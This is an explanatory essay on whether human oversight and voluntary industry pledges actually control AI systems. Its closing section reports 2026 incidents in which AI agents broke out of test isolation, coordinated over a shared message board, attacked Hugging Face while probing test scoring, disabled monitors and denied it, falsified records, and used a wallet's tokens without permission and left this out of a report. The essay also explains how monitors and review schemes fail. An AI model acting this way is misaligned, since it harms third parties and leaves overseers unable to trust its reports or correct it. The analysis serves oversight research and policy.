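In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He concluded that people cannot do what most of these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because having a reviewer gives officials a reason to adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have had to reject or repair. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and to give the public a say before going ahead.

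In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A control room light showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was closed, but the valve had stuck open. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

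The invoice clerk could end up in the same position. The clerk's name is on every approval, so after a fraud the company can point to the clerk as the person who let the payment through, even if it allowed only a few seconds for each decision. A safeguard that catches little can therefore still be useful to the organisation that runs it.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where an organisation presents a system as supervised by people although the reviewer has no practical capacity to exercise independent judgement. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or any incentive to object. Their article is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common this is. They say an organisation can look for it by planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers detect, recording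 how long reviewers spend on each case, and tracking how often they override the system or pass a case to someone senior. It can also ask whether reviewers' objections ever changed an outcome.

Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a high approval rate is ambiguous, since it could mean that the work is good or that the reviewer has stopped checking it. Planted errors can help show whether the reviewer is still checking, just as they can help test an AI monitor that raises no alarm.

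The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's decisions, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

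These duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them through an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. An ordinary coding agent of the kind that Dissanayake and colleagues tested would usually fall outside Article 14.

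Article 14 comes closer to Kasneci and Kasneci's conditions than critics sometimes acknowledge, because it names automation bias and requires that reviewers be able to stop the system. However, it sets no minimum share of faults that they must catch. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks list what overseers should be able to do but barely address whether anyone could realistically do it at every decision. A provider might satisfy Article 14's wording with a warning about automation bias and a stop button, without knowing whether anyone would press the button in time.

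### When nobody can oversee a system

Manheim and Homewood accept that a well-designed system can use a human in the loop for effective control, but they object to treating the person's presence as proof that the control is effective.

Their argument starts from the point that an overseer who can't recognise a failure can't correct it or even report it accurately. To recognise failures, the overseer has to understand the system's inputs and outputs, how its parts work together, and how it responds when circumstances change. A second reviewer can catch some of the faults that a tired or careless reviewer missed, but adding reviewers doesn't help if nobody understands the system well enough to know what a fault looks like.

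To prevent harm, a reviewer must also understand a problem and react before the damage occurs. Manheim and Homewood think this rules out meaningful real-time review of the changes AI makes to complex software, because even the programmers who work on such software often don't know what a change will do. Automated tests may still catch errors, and for some properties a mathematical proof can rule them out.

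Review after the event avoids the problem of speed, but it protects people only if someone can undo the harm. Banks can often detect a fraudulent payment in time to reverse it. When the harm is irreversible, people can still learn from a later review, and the prospect of one can give managers a reason to be careful, but the review comes too late for whoever was hurt. Manheim and Homewood therefore consider such review insufficient to prevent a loss of control over AI.

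Oversight that once worked can also stop working when people use the system differently. Manheim and Homewood imagine a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on a passenger who can take over in heavy rain. If parents start sending their children to school in it alone, the plan fails even though nobody has changed the car. The most advanced AI systems may also fail in ways nobody has thought of, and a reviewer can hardly be told to look out for those failures.

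Manheim and Homewood therefore want developers and the organisations that use their systems to argue, for each risk, that the supervision is sufficient. Their template for documenting a method of supervision has seven entries. For the invoice clerk, the company would name the method, approving payments, and record that it operates before the money leaves. It would list the risks the clerk is supposed to reduce, such as false invoices, and describe what the clerk does. It would then set out what the method needs, including enough time and access to the contracts, and how it could fail, such as through fatigue. The last entry is a plan for reviewing the arrangement. Manheim and Homewood say that outsiders cannot tell a claim of oversight from safetywashing unless they can examine such an explanation.

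To grade organisations, they adapt a scale that Microsoft researchers had devised for responsible AI:

1. The team has not defined the risks, does not measure its controls and publishes nothing about them. Manheim and Homewood say outsiders should regard any controls at this level as safetywashing, which may do additional harm through false assurance.
2. The team publicises some safeguards but has a patchy view of the risks and leaves important ones uncovered. It often claims wrongly that oversight deals with a risk, or that the risk is not yet serious enough to matter.
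3. The team correctly matches risks to methods in public, but has no complete process for monitoring every important risk.
4. The team also weighs trade-offs and documents suitable safeguards, but only for some stages of the system's life, or without continuous monitoring and reviews planned in advance.
5. The team covers all the relevant risks, including those that others have disclosed in similar systems. It publishes its safeguards before even internal use, and it watches for new uses and for risks that it failed to foresee.

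The scale would expose a company whose claim to have a "human in the loop" is empty. But it grades how well a team identifies, documents and monitors risks, and even the top level does not require reviewers to catch any particular share of faults. An organisation could therefore climb the scale by showing that its procedures exist, which is what Power's auditors confirm, while its reviewers still miss most of what matters. Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure that would fill part of this gap. It multiplies the share of faults that reach a reviewer (coverage), the share of those that the reviewer spots (detection) and the share of those that someone fixes (remediation).

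### The arithmetic of a reviewer's day

To illustrate this measure, suppose the invoice agent takes 2,000 actions a day and 40 of them are faulty. The clerk needs five minutes to review an action properly, so 100 reviews fill a working day of a little over eight hours.

Those 100 actions make up 5 per cent of the total, so if the clerk picks them at random, they will contain two of the 40 faults on an average day. A clerk who spots 60 per cent of those will catch an average of 1.2 a day, or 3 per cent of all faults. The company could truthfully say that a trained person reviews the agent's work every day, but 97 per cent of the faults would get through.

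The company might respond by making the clerk approve all 2,000 actions. The clerk would then review every faulty action, but would have only 15 seconds for each of the 2,000. If the clerk's detection rate fell to 5 per cent, the company would catch two faults a day, barely more than before.

Suppose an automatic filter selects 100 suspicious actions for review, and these include 80 per cent of the faults. The same clerk, working the same hours with the same skill, now catches 48 per cent of all faults.

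| Arrangement (invented figures) | Share of faults the clerk sees | Share of those the clerk spots | Share of all faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 actions picked at random | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| All 2,000 actions, 15 seconds each | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 100 actions picked by a filter | 80% | 60% | 48% |

The calculation supports critics who say that a reviewer's presence proves very little, because the clerks in the first and third rows are equally diligent. But it also supports the researchers who defend oversight, because it shows that a company can make its reviewer 16 times as effective without hiring anyone.

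The 48 per cent depends on several things going well. If the clerk spotted only 39 per cent of the faults, as the programmers did in Dissanayake's study, the company would catch just under a third of all the faults. If instead the company could reverse only half of the bad payments in time, it would prevent the harm from 24 per cent of the faults.

The filter also leaves eight faults a day among the 1,900 actions that nobody reviews, possibly of a kind it never flags. A second clerk who checked 20 of those actions at random each day would review a faulty one about every 12 days and notice the fault in one about every 20 days, so the company would be slow to learn what its filter misses. Knowing the average also doesn't help much if the faults that slip through are the most expensive ones. A company needs to work out the figures separately for each serious kind of fault.

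### Design as the answer to the critics

People who defend human review can accept nearly all of this evidence and reply that it shows only that badly designed review fails. Bainbridge's operators, the radiologists and the invoice clerk all had to judge a machine under conditions someone else had chosen, and different conditions might produce different results.

Dissanayake's experiment offers some support. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants fixed 28 per cent of the hidden faults before this and 51 per cent afterwards. They became better at recognising a fault when they found evidence of it, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and participants remained as confident as before when they were wrong.

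An obvious failure also seemed to make participants more alert, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task in which the automatic check had failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a company can't rely on a single warning or an annual training day to keep its reviewers alert.

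Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the software and to how employers manage reviewers. Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the agent's, so that its answer doesn't influence theirs. The agent could stop before a consequential step and offer alternatives instead of a single plan. It could also finish a logical unit of work before submitting it for review, so that reviewers get fewer requests. Automatic checks could handle anything that needs no judgement. Employers could limit the length of shifts, rotate reviewers between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They could also ensure that reviewers don't benefit from approving the work.

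Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors, and suggest giving a reviewer who misses them a break, a different task or more training. Planted errors might keep reviewers attentive as well as measure their performance, because a clerk who knows that some of today's invoices are false has a reason to keep looking. Bainbridge's operators lost attention because almost nothing happened on their displays.

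Such changes have drawbacks. According to Mitchell and colleagues, early evidence suggests that people may dislike systems designed to stop them from relying on AI too much. Monitoring how long reviewers take and how often they object is also a form of workplace surveillance, and employees may learn to improve their figures without reviewing any better. A clerk whose employer expects some objections might reject a few harmless invoices every day. Breaks, second reviewers and unaided practice also take up some of the time the company hoped to save by buying the agent.

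Most of the list consists of proposals drawn from research on other kinds of automation. Sensible ideas can fail, as the display that made people faster and more confident but no more accurate shows. Kasneci and Kasneci therefore recommend that organisations test reviewing power directly. For safety-critical decisions, they recommend a minimum time for each review and access to the original evidence. They also want a named person to be responsible for the safety of the whole system, and limits, set in advance, on how much failure the organisation will accept before withdrawing it.

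Good review design can help most with work like the clerk's, where the company knows what a false invoice looks like, can plant some, and can often get its money back. It can help much less in cases where Manheim and Homewood think oversight is impossible, because people can't plant faults they haven't imagined, and more time doesn't help a reviewer who wouldn't recognise the fault.

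## Who gains when people believe AI is under control?

AI companies gain the most. When people believe AI is under control, customers are more willing to buy it, investors are more willing to fund larger systems, and legislators see less need for a law. A government that wants rapid development also gains, because it can point to safeguards without having to impose any, while the public gains only if AI really is under control.

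Critics of the industry therefore look at how talk of control benefits the people who spread it. Their case doesn't depend on showing that any particular safeguard fails, because a company could run an excellent filter and still use it to persuade a parliament not to regulate the rest of its work.

### The makers as guardians

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema magazine, O'Sullivan observes that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are the ones building it. He thinks the warnings help them. If the great danger is a future machine that only a few engineers understand, those engineers become "humanity's reluctant guardians", and everyone else has to rely on them. He notes that this role also requires huge investment, little regulation and decisions made by a small group.

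Each company says that if it slows down, a less careful rival will overtake it, so moving fast begins to look like the safe choice. O'Sullivan says that safety teams give the companies moral cover. The teams' research on preventing extinction makes the business look like a rescue mission, and ordinary rules about workers or pollution seem trivial by comparison.

His best evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions but had no formal control over the board, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned and board members resigned. So the board could not use its authority to restrain Altman when a large investor and most of the staff objected. The episode is weaker evidence about motives, because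 employees may have backed Altman out of loyalty, self-interest or a belief that the board was wrong.

The claim about regulation is harder to sustain. O'Sullivan complains that US Executive Order 14110 on AI put its strictest duties on the developers of very large models. But those developers are the supposed guardians, and the order required them to share technical information with the government and show that their models stayed within safety limits. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who share much of his scepticism, describe a Californian bill that campaigners against extinction risk helped to draft. It would have created an oversight board, compulsory safety tests and legal liability for large companies. The governor vetoed it, and President Trump later revoked the executive order. Warnings of catastrophe have therefore led to attempts at strict regulation as well as requests for trust.

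O'Sullivan also complains that people who worry about future machines neglect the harm that present ones do. He describes Amazon warehouse workers whose devices set their routes and monitor their breaks, and poorly paid moderators who view images of abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them. Discussions of AI safety rarely mention how this work affects the moderators, even though it makes AI products safer for users.

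Bareis and colleagues offer some support. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 for work on AI and existential risk and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers, each read by at least two of them. They found many bold claims with little evidence, and few papers that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They quote another scholar's phrase for such concerns, "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have. Their review shows what these papers leave out, but it can't show that legislators would have done more for warehouse workers if nobody had written them. They also acknowledge that much of the debate takes place in books and blogs outside the databases.

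O'Sullivan concedes that the abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions about control and long-term risk. He would also let governments require developers to demonstrate safety before deployment and would accept international limits on the most dangerous research, but he objects to who makes the decisions.

### Promising to slow down

A company can also gain by promising restraint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that safety research and regulation need time to keep up with AI. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence and security magazine, warns that such calls may become "performative restraint", in which companies acknowledge the danger of rapid development and announce voluntary safeguards, but keep most of the power to decide what those safeguards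 require.

The essay cites a March 2023 open letter in which thousands of signatories asked for a public pause in developing the most powerful systems. No such pause followed, and three years later some of the people advancing the technology were again warning that it might be moving too fast.

The author also describes a form of regulatory capture that doesn't need lobbying. The companies hold the models, much of the expertise and the records of what has gone wrong, so a regulator who wants to know whether a company is being careful enough has to ask the company. After OpenAI's agents attacked another firm in July 2026, outside investigators examined the case, but OpenAI chose the period they studied and supplied much of the data.

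The War on the Rocks essay presents performative restraint as a risk but accepts that voluntary action has some value. OpenAI found the behaviour through its own tests and told the public, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from that disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave something up when they paused some of their training during 2026. The charge of performative restraint is strongest where a company can announce that it is being careful without giving anything up.

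### Safetywashing

Critics call this kind of gain "safetywashing". In a 2022 post of that name, Adam Scholl adapted the term from "greenwashing", which describes companies that exaggerate what they do for the environment. His example was an oil company that spent little on a butterfly reserve and millions on advertisements about it. Scholl feared that, as concern about AI grew, companies would find it similarly cheap to look safe.

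Richard Ren and colleagues gave the word "safetywashing" a measurable meaning in a 2024 paper, also called *Safetywashing*. They asked whether standard AI safety tests measure anything apart from how capable a model is. They took dozens of language models' scores on common tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined them statistically into one capability score per model. They then calculated how strongly results on each safety test correlated with that score.

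Scores on many safety tests closely tracked general capability. On one popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the correlation with general capability was roughly 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. If a company announces that its new model has gained 20 points on this test, the gain may come only from building a bigger model, not from any other work on safety. Other tests did not follow this pattern. On one that measured knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse from a safety point of view.

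A safety test that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect whatever the cause. The mistake is to present the gain as the result of safety work. Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to report how closely a safety test tracks capability, and to focus on problems that making models bigger doesn't solve.

The figures describe models from 2024 and earlier and may not hold for the systems of late 2026. A good score may now also reflect a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

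### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Companies' promises are easier to judge than their motives, because anyone can ask who wrote a promise, who checks it and what happens if the company breaks it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, among the first documents of its kind, is a good example. From 2023 it included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards weren't adequate for the model it was building.

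Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The company now relies more on published plans for its safety work and on reports about its models' risks.

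O'Sullivan objects to this reasoning, but it isn't absurd. If a rival would release an equally dangerous model a month later, a pause by Anthropic alone might not protect anyone for long. But if two equally advanced developers both followed the new rule, neither would ever have to stop, however dangerous their models became, because neither would have a lead. The rule can restrain a company that is clearly ahead, but it gives the least protection in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

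Anthropic wrote the policy and can change it. Outsiders can read its reports, but the company decides whether its lead is significant and so whether the condition for a pause applies. If the company broke the policy, the main penalty would be embarrassment and the loss of customers or staff who had relied on the policy.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its four commitments:

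1. Each company will run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team will make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
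4. An independent committee of the board of directors will receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord isn't legally enforceable and that Trump called it "morally binding". The leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. As Vellante noted in *The AI control gap* (2026), the accord creates no public authority with a right to inspect the companies, no conditions they must meet and no penalty if they fail. If an auditor found a serious fault, the accord would give no one outside the company the power to order the company to stop.

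The White House published the accord jointly with the companies whose conduct it covers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that those companies will also arrange the assessments, because the accord names no common auditor or testing method. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Desai (2026) adds that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls to assess them, or agree on a scope that leaves out its worst risks, and still keep its promise. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and might gain business from stricter rules, but anyone can confirm the omissions by reading the accord.

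The phrase "operating as intended" leaves another gap because an auditor could confirm that a monitor is running without finding out how much it misses, as with the audits that Power studied. The accord would be stronger if it called for auditors to report what share of planted faults the controls caught.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote the day after the signing that the accord "should give people more confidence" that the technology would work as intended. The companies had not yet agreed when to put the checks in place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they did so on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire the external auditors by 31 December 2026, three months after Zuckerberg's statement, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls a month later, by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to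 have the board committees meet by the same day in January.

### What a voluntary promise can still do

Defenders of such promises can reply that laws often begin this way. The accord itself says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops. Large developers published safety frameworks voluntarily before California's Senate Bill 53 required them to. In Illinois, Senate Bill 315 requires independent audits from 2028, something the accord's signatories have only promised. Companies that have already hired auditors will find it harder to tell legislators that audits are impossible.

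A voluntary promise can also delay a law, because legislators may decide that the problem is already being handled. Vellante quotes Matt Calkins, a software executive, who points out that governments require banks and power plants to take precautions in advance, rather than trusting them to behave well and waiting for lawsuits after a disaster. The accord may speed up such rules or replace them, depending on what legislators do with it. A law requiring an auditor would still need the definition of independence that Desai found missing.

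A published promise also lets outsiders notice when a company retreats from it. Journalists could report that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause because the earlier versions were public. A rival that had never made such a pledge drew no such coverage. Critics who count only broken promises will therefore be hardest on the companies that promised most, and may encourage the others to keep their statements vague.

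The most useful promises are those that an outsider can check. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman had pledged to match this at OpenAI. A general promise to "pace the frontier" is almost impossible to break, because nobody can say exactly how slow a careful pace would be. But an outsider can check whether evaluators have desks and access. Anyone can also ask the two companies who the evaluators are, who chose them and whether they may publish without permission.

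Embedded evaluators could also answer part of the objection in War on the Rocks that outside scrutiny of OpenAI's agents began only after the company had discovered the problem and decided how to describe it. Evaluators already inside the company, with access to the raw records, might notice such a problem first. They would still need someone with the power to act on what they found, and neither company has given an evaluator the authority to stop a training run.

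### Critics who want opposite things

The critics agree that companies shouldn't be the judges of their own safety, but they disagree about the danger. O'Sullivan and the sceptics Bareis and colleagues describe think talk of controlling superintelligence exaggerates the power of machines and flatters their makers. Many alignment researchers think instead that promises of control hide a real risk of extinction. The War on the Rocks essay falls between them, taking the behaviour of advanced agents very seriously and distrusting the companies' account of it.

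This disagreement can make it too easy to accuse a company of self-interest. One critic can call a company's warning that its model is dangerous an advertisement for the model's power, while another can call an assurance that the model is safe false comfort. Either may be right in a particular case, but a critic who used both arguments could condemn the company whatever it said, and readers would learn nothing about the model from the criticism.

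The two camps have different reasons to be disappointed by the accord. It lists hacking and biological and chemical threats but leaves out the monitoring of workers, biased decisions and police surveillance, as O'Sullivan would expect. It also doesn't limit how powerful a model the signatories may build, which is what people who fear extinction want most. A law could satisfy one camp without addressing the other's main complaint. Strict audits of the software that manages warehouse workers would not restrain a superintelligence, nor would a ban on building one change how those workers are managed.

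## What did the incidents of 2026 show about the safeguards?

In the most serious incidents of 2026, AI agents escaped from tests in which developers had left some safeguards off, set others up badly or failed to act on an alarm. The worst began at OpenAI, where a monitoring tool raised an alarm two weeks before the agents attacked another company, but staff let the test continue. After the attack became public, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their training, and OpenAI held back a model it had planned to release. Critics of control and defenders of oversight can both find support in these events.

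### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents communicated anyway, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They were apparently trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face then had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express.

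In a lawsuit on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict controls and with constant oversight (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He still has to prove this. OpenAI's own post of 21 July, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), is easier to check. In it, the company said that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" and also announced that its models had left that environment. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the isolation beforehand, so its own staff probably felt reassured too, as the Coast Guard did before the Alaska oil spill.

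OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission during training. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices unpermitted internet access and an agent using a shared message board. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace the activity to the hacking test, and the on-call team advises that the test need not stop. |
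| 5 July | After the agents' activity makes an internal service crash, OpenAI takes the service offline and tightens access to it. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the intrusion affected its own data. |
| 19 July | Another monitoring alarm leads OpenAI to investigate activity inside its own network. |
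| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence connecting its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports. |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to discover that its own agents were probably responsible. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that Hugging Face had by then detected and stopped the attack without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack when it disclosed it, and had already gone to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's report mentions no alarm about the attack on Hugging Face. The alarm of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network, and staff linked it to the Hugging Face attack after finding Hugging Face login details among files the agents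 had stored.

The longer delay, of almost eight weeks, is more troubling. It ran from 26 May, when a team saw some of this behaviour, to 19 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or understand what it meant, when they dealt with the crash in early July. They repaired the service and restarted the tests, and a day later agents were communicating and reaching the internet again.

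The alarm of 27 June shows the difference between oversight and control. The tool detected a problem and people correctly traced it to the test, so they had oversight, but they did not use it to control anything. If they had stopped the test and looked at what the agents had been doing, they might have prevented the attack a fortnight later.

### How much of this account can outsiders check?

The outside investigators were two employees of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had helped start the AI control programme. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' work. They had far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

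Wijk and colleagues say their scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process, the earlier incidents in training, and the later break-in to OpenAI's own network. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, which they had not seen before publication. Their findings therefore support the account of what the agents did to Hugging Face, but the account of what OpenAI's staff noticed and why they let the test continue comes from OpenAI.

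METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove unpublished information from the report. The investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some decisions about wording, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where the report was posted, blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

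### Safeguards that were not running

OpenAI had turned off some safeguards on purpose, because a capability assessment should show the most a model can do. A model that refuses to hack would score badly on a hacking test however skilled it was. But this reason applies only to safeguards that change the result. A monitor that alerts staff when an agent leaves the test doesn't lower the agent's score on legitimate work.

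OpenAI already had such monitors, which examine the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the monitors were not running on the tests behind the attack. It estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

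That estimate is plausible but probably generous. OpenAI made it itself, after using what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. Monitors tuned after an incident will usually detect that incident when tested on it again. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and nobody had stopped the test on 27 June.

The company later built a test of how readily its models attack the computer systems around them. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. Customers may therefore have had much better protection than Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part in the test.

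OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas in June the on-call team could let the test run because nobody had shown it to be dangerous. The new rule would still have failed on 27 June if nobody had graded that alarm as severe.

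### Other incidents, and how long they went unnoticed

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By September it had disclosed four such cases, according to Hindustan Times. In all of them, someone had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. One model deleted records and downloaded user data from a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target.

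Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* contrasts the two companies' failures. OpenAI's agents seem to have identified the boundary and worked around it. Anthropic's models seem to have treated the real systems as part of the exercise, and they used fairly ordinary techniques. Anthropic's cases are therefore weaker evidence than OpenAI's that models have become hard to contain, but stronger evidence that a company can believe it has isolated its models when it hasn't.

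OpenAI's agents had also hacked government sites, one of them in Australia, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, as Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, described them as the first reports under a new disclosure framework. In October the company reported that agents its staff were using had removed or silenced monitoring, and that one had denied doing so, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti AI disattivano i controlli*. On 18 November it disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

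Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ* describes a smaller case of such behaviour that went unnoticed for 91 days. On 26 June an OpenAI model used tokens from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission and left this out of its final report. The tokens belonged to a test network and had no real value. OpenAI found the episode on 25 September, when it extended its monitoring to old records.

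Nobody knows how many cases there were. Bonta counts 80 known incidents at OpenAI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day across the industry in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. These counts depend on what people report, and many more people were looking for incidents after July. They are also based on a looser definition of "loss of control" than the one Bengio and colleagues use. Even the Hugging Face attack does not meet that stricter definition, because people stopped it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the looser sense when he says that OpenAI lost control of a large part of its computing infrastructure.

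### Harder models or neglected precautions?

Many AI safety researchers see the incidents mainly as a failure of alignment. They expect capable agents to learn to hide their reasoning, and such incidents to become more common and more damaging. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot (an incident short of catastrophe that could move people to act) and feared it might be the last such warning.

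There is good evidence for part of this reading. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that its training had rewarded some of the cheating. Wijk and colleagues found agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. They also found small falsifications by the agents in about 7 per cent of the records they examined, which is worrying because any later review depends on such records. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta's lawsuit also cites an OpenAI research report from November, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

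Security practitioners tend to blame the company. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* points out that they already knew an agent could escape its limits and affect a third party. It advises testing the whole system around an agent and enforcing permissions outside the model, so that the agent can't grant itself access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's report that the company had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. Bonta makes the same argument in legal terms, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" in a quote from Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found.

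OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to a summary by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. OpenAI's account also points to a simpler fault in the test. Before the attack, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI now trains its models to say that a task is broken and stop. It could also have removed the tasks it knew were impossible, or limited how long an agent could keep trying, without solving any deep problem in alignment or security.

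### Kapoor and Narayanan change their minds

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects depend largely on the organisations that use it. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they say known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions. They don't think old security methods will be enough for future agents. They want more research on control, better tools based on what researchers already know, and changes inside companies so that people use those tools. They would also make companies legally liable for what their agents do.

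They argue that further investment in control is likely to do more good than further investment in alignment, because control techniques exist but companies have put too little emphasis on them, so there is still a lot to gain. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with more capable agents if companies and governments pay for it.

They also admit that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. Their earlier optimism depended on how organisations behave. If a rich and well-informed company didn't switch on monitors it already owned, the existence of a good technique is weak evidence that anyone will be using it when it is needed.

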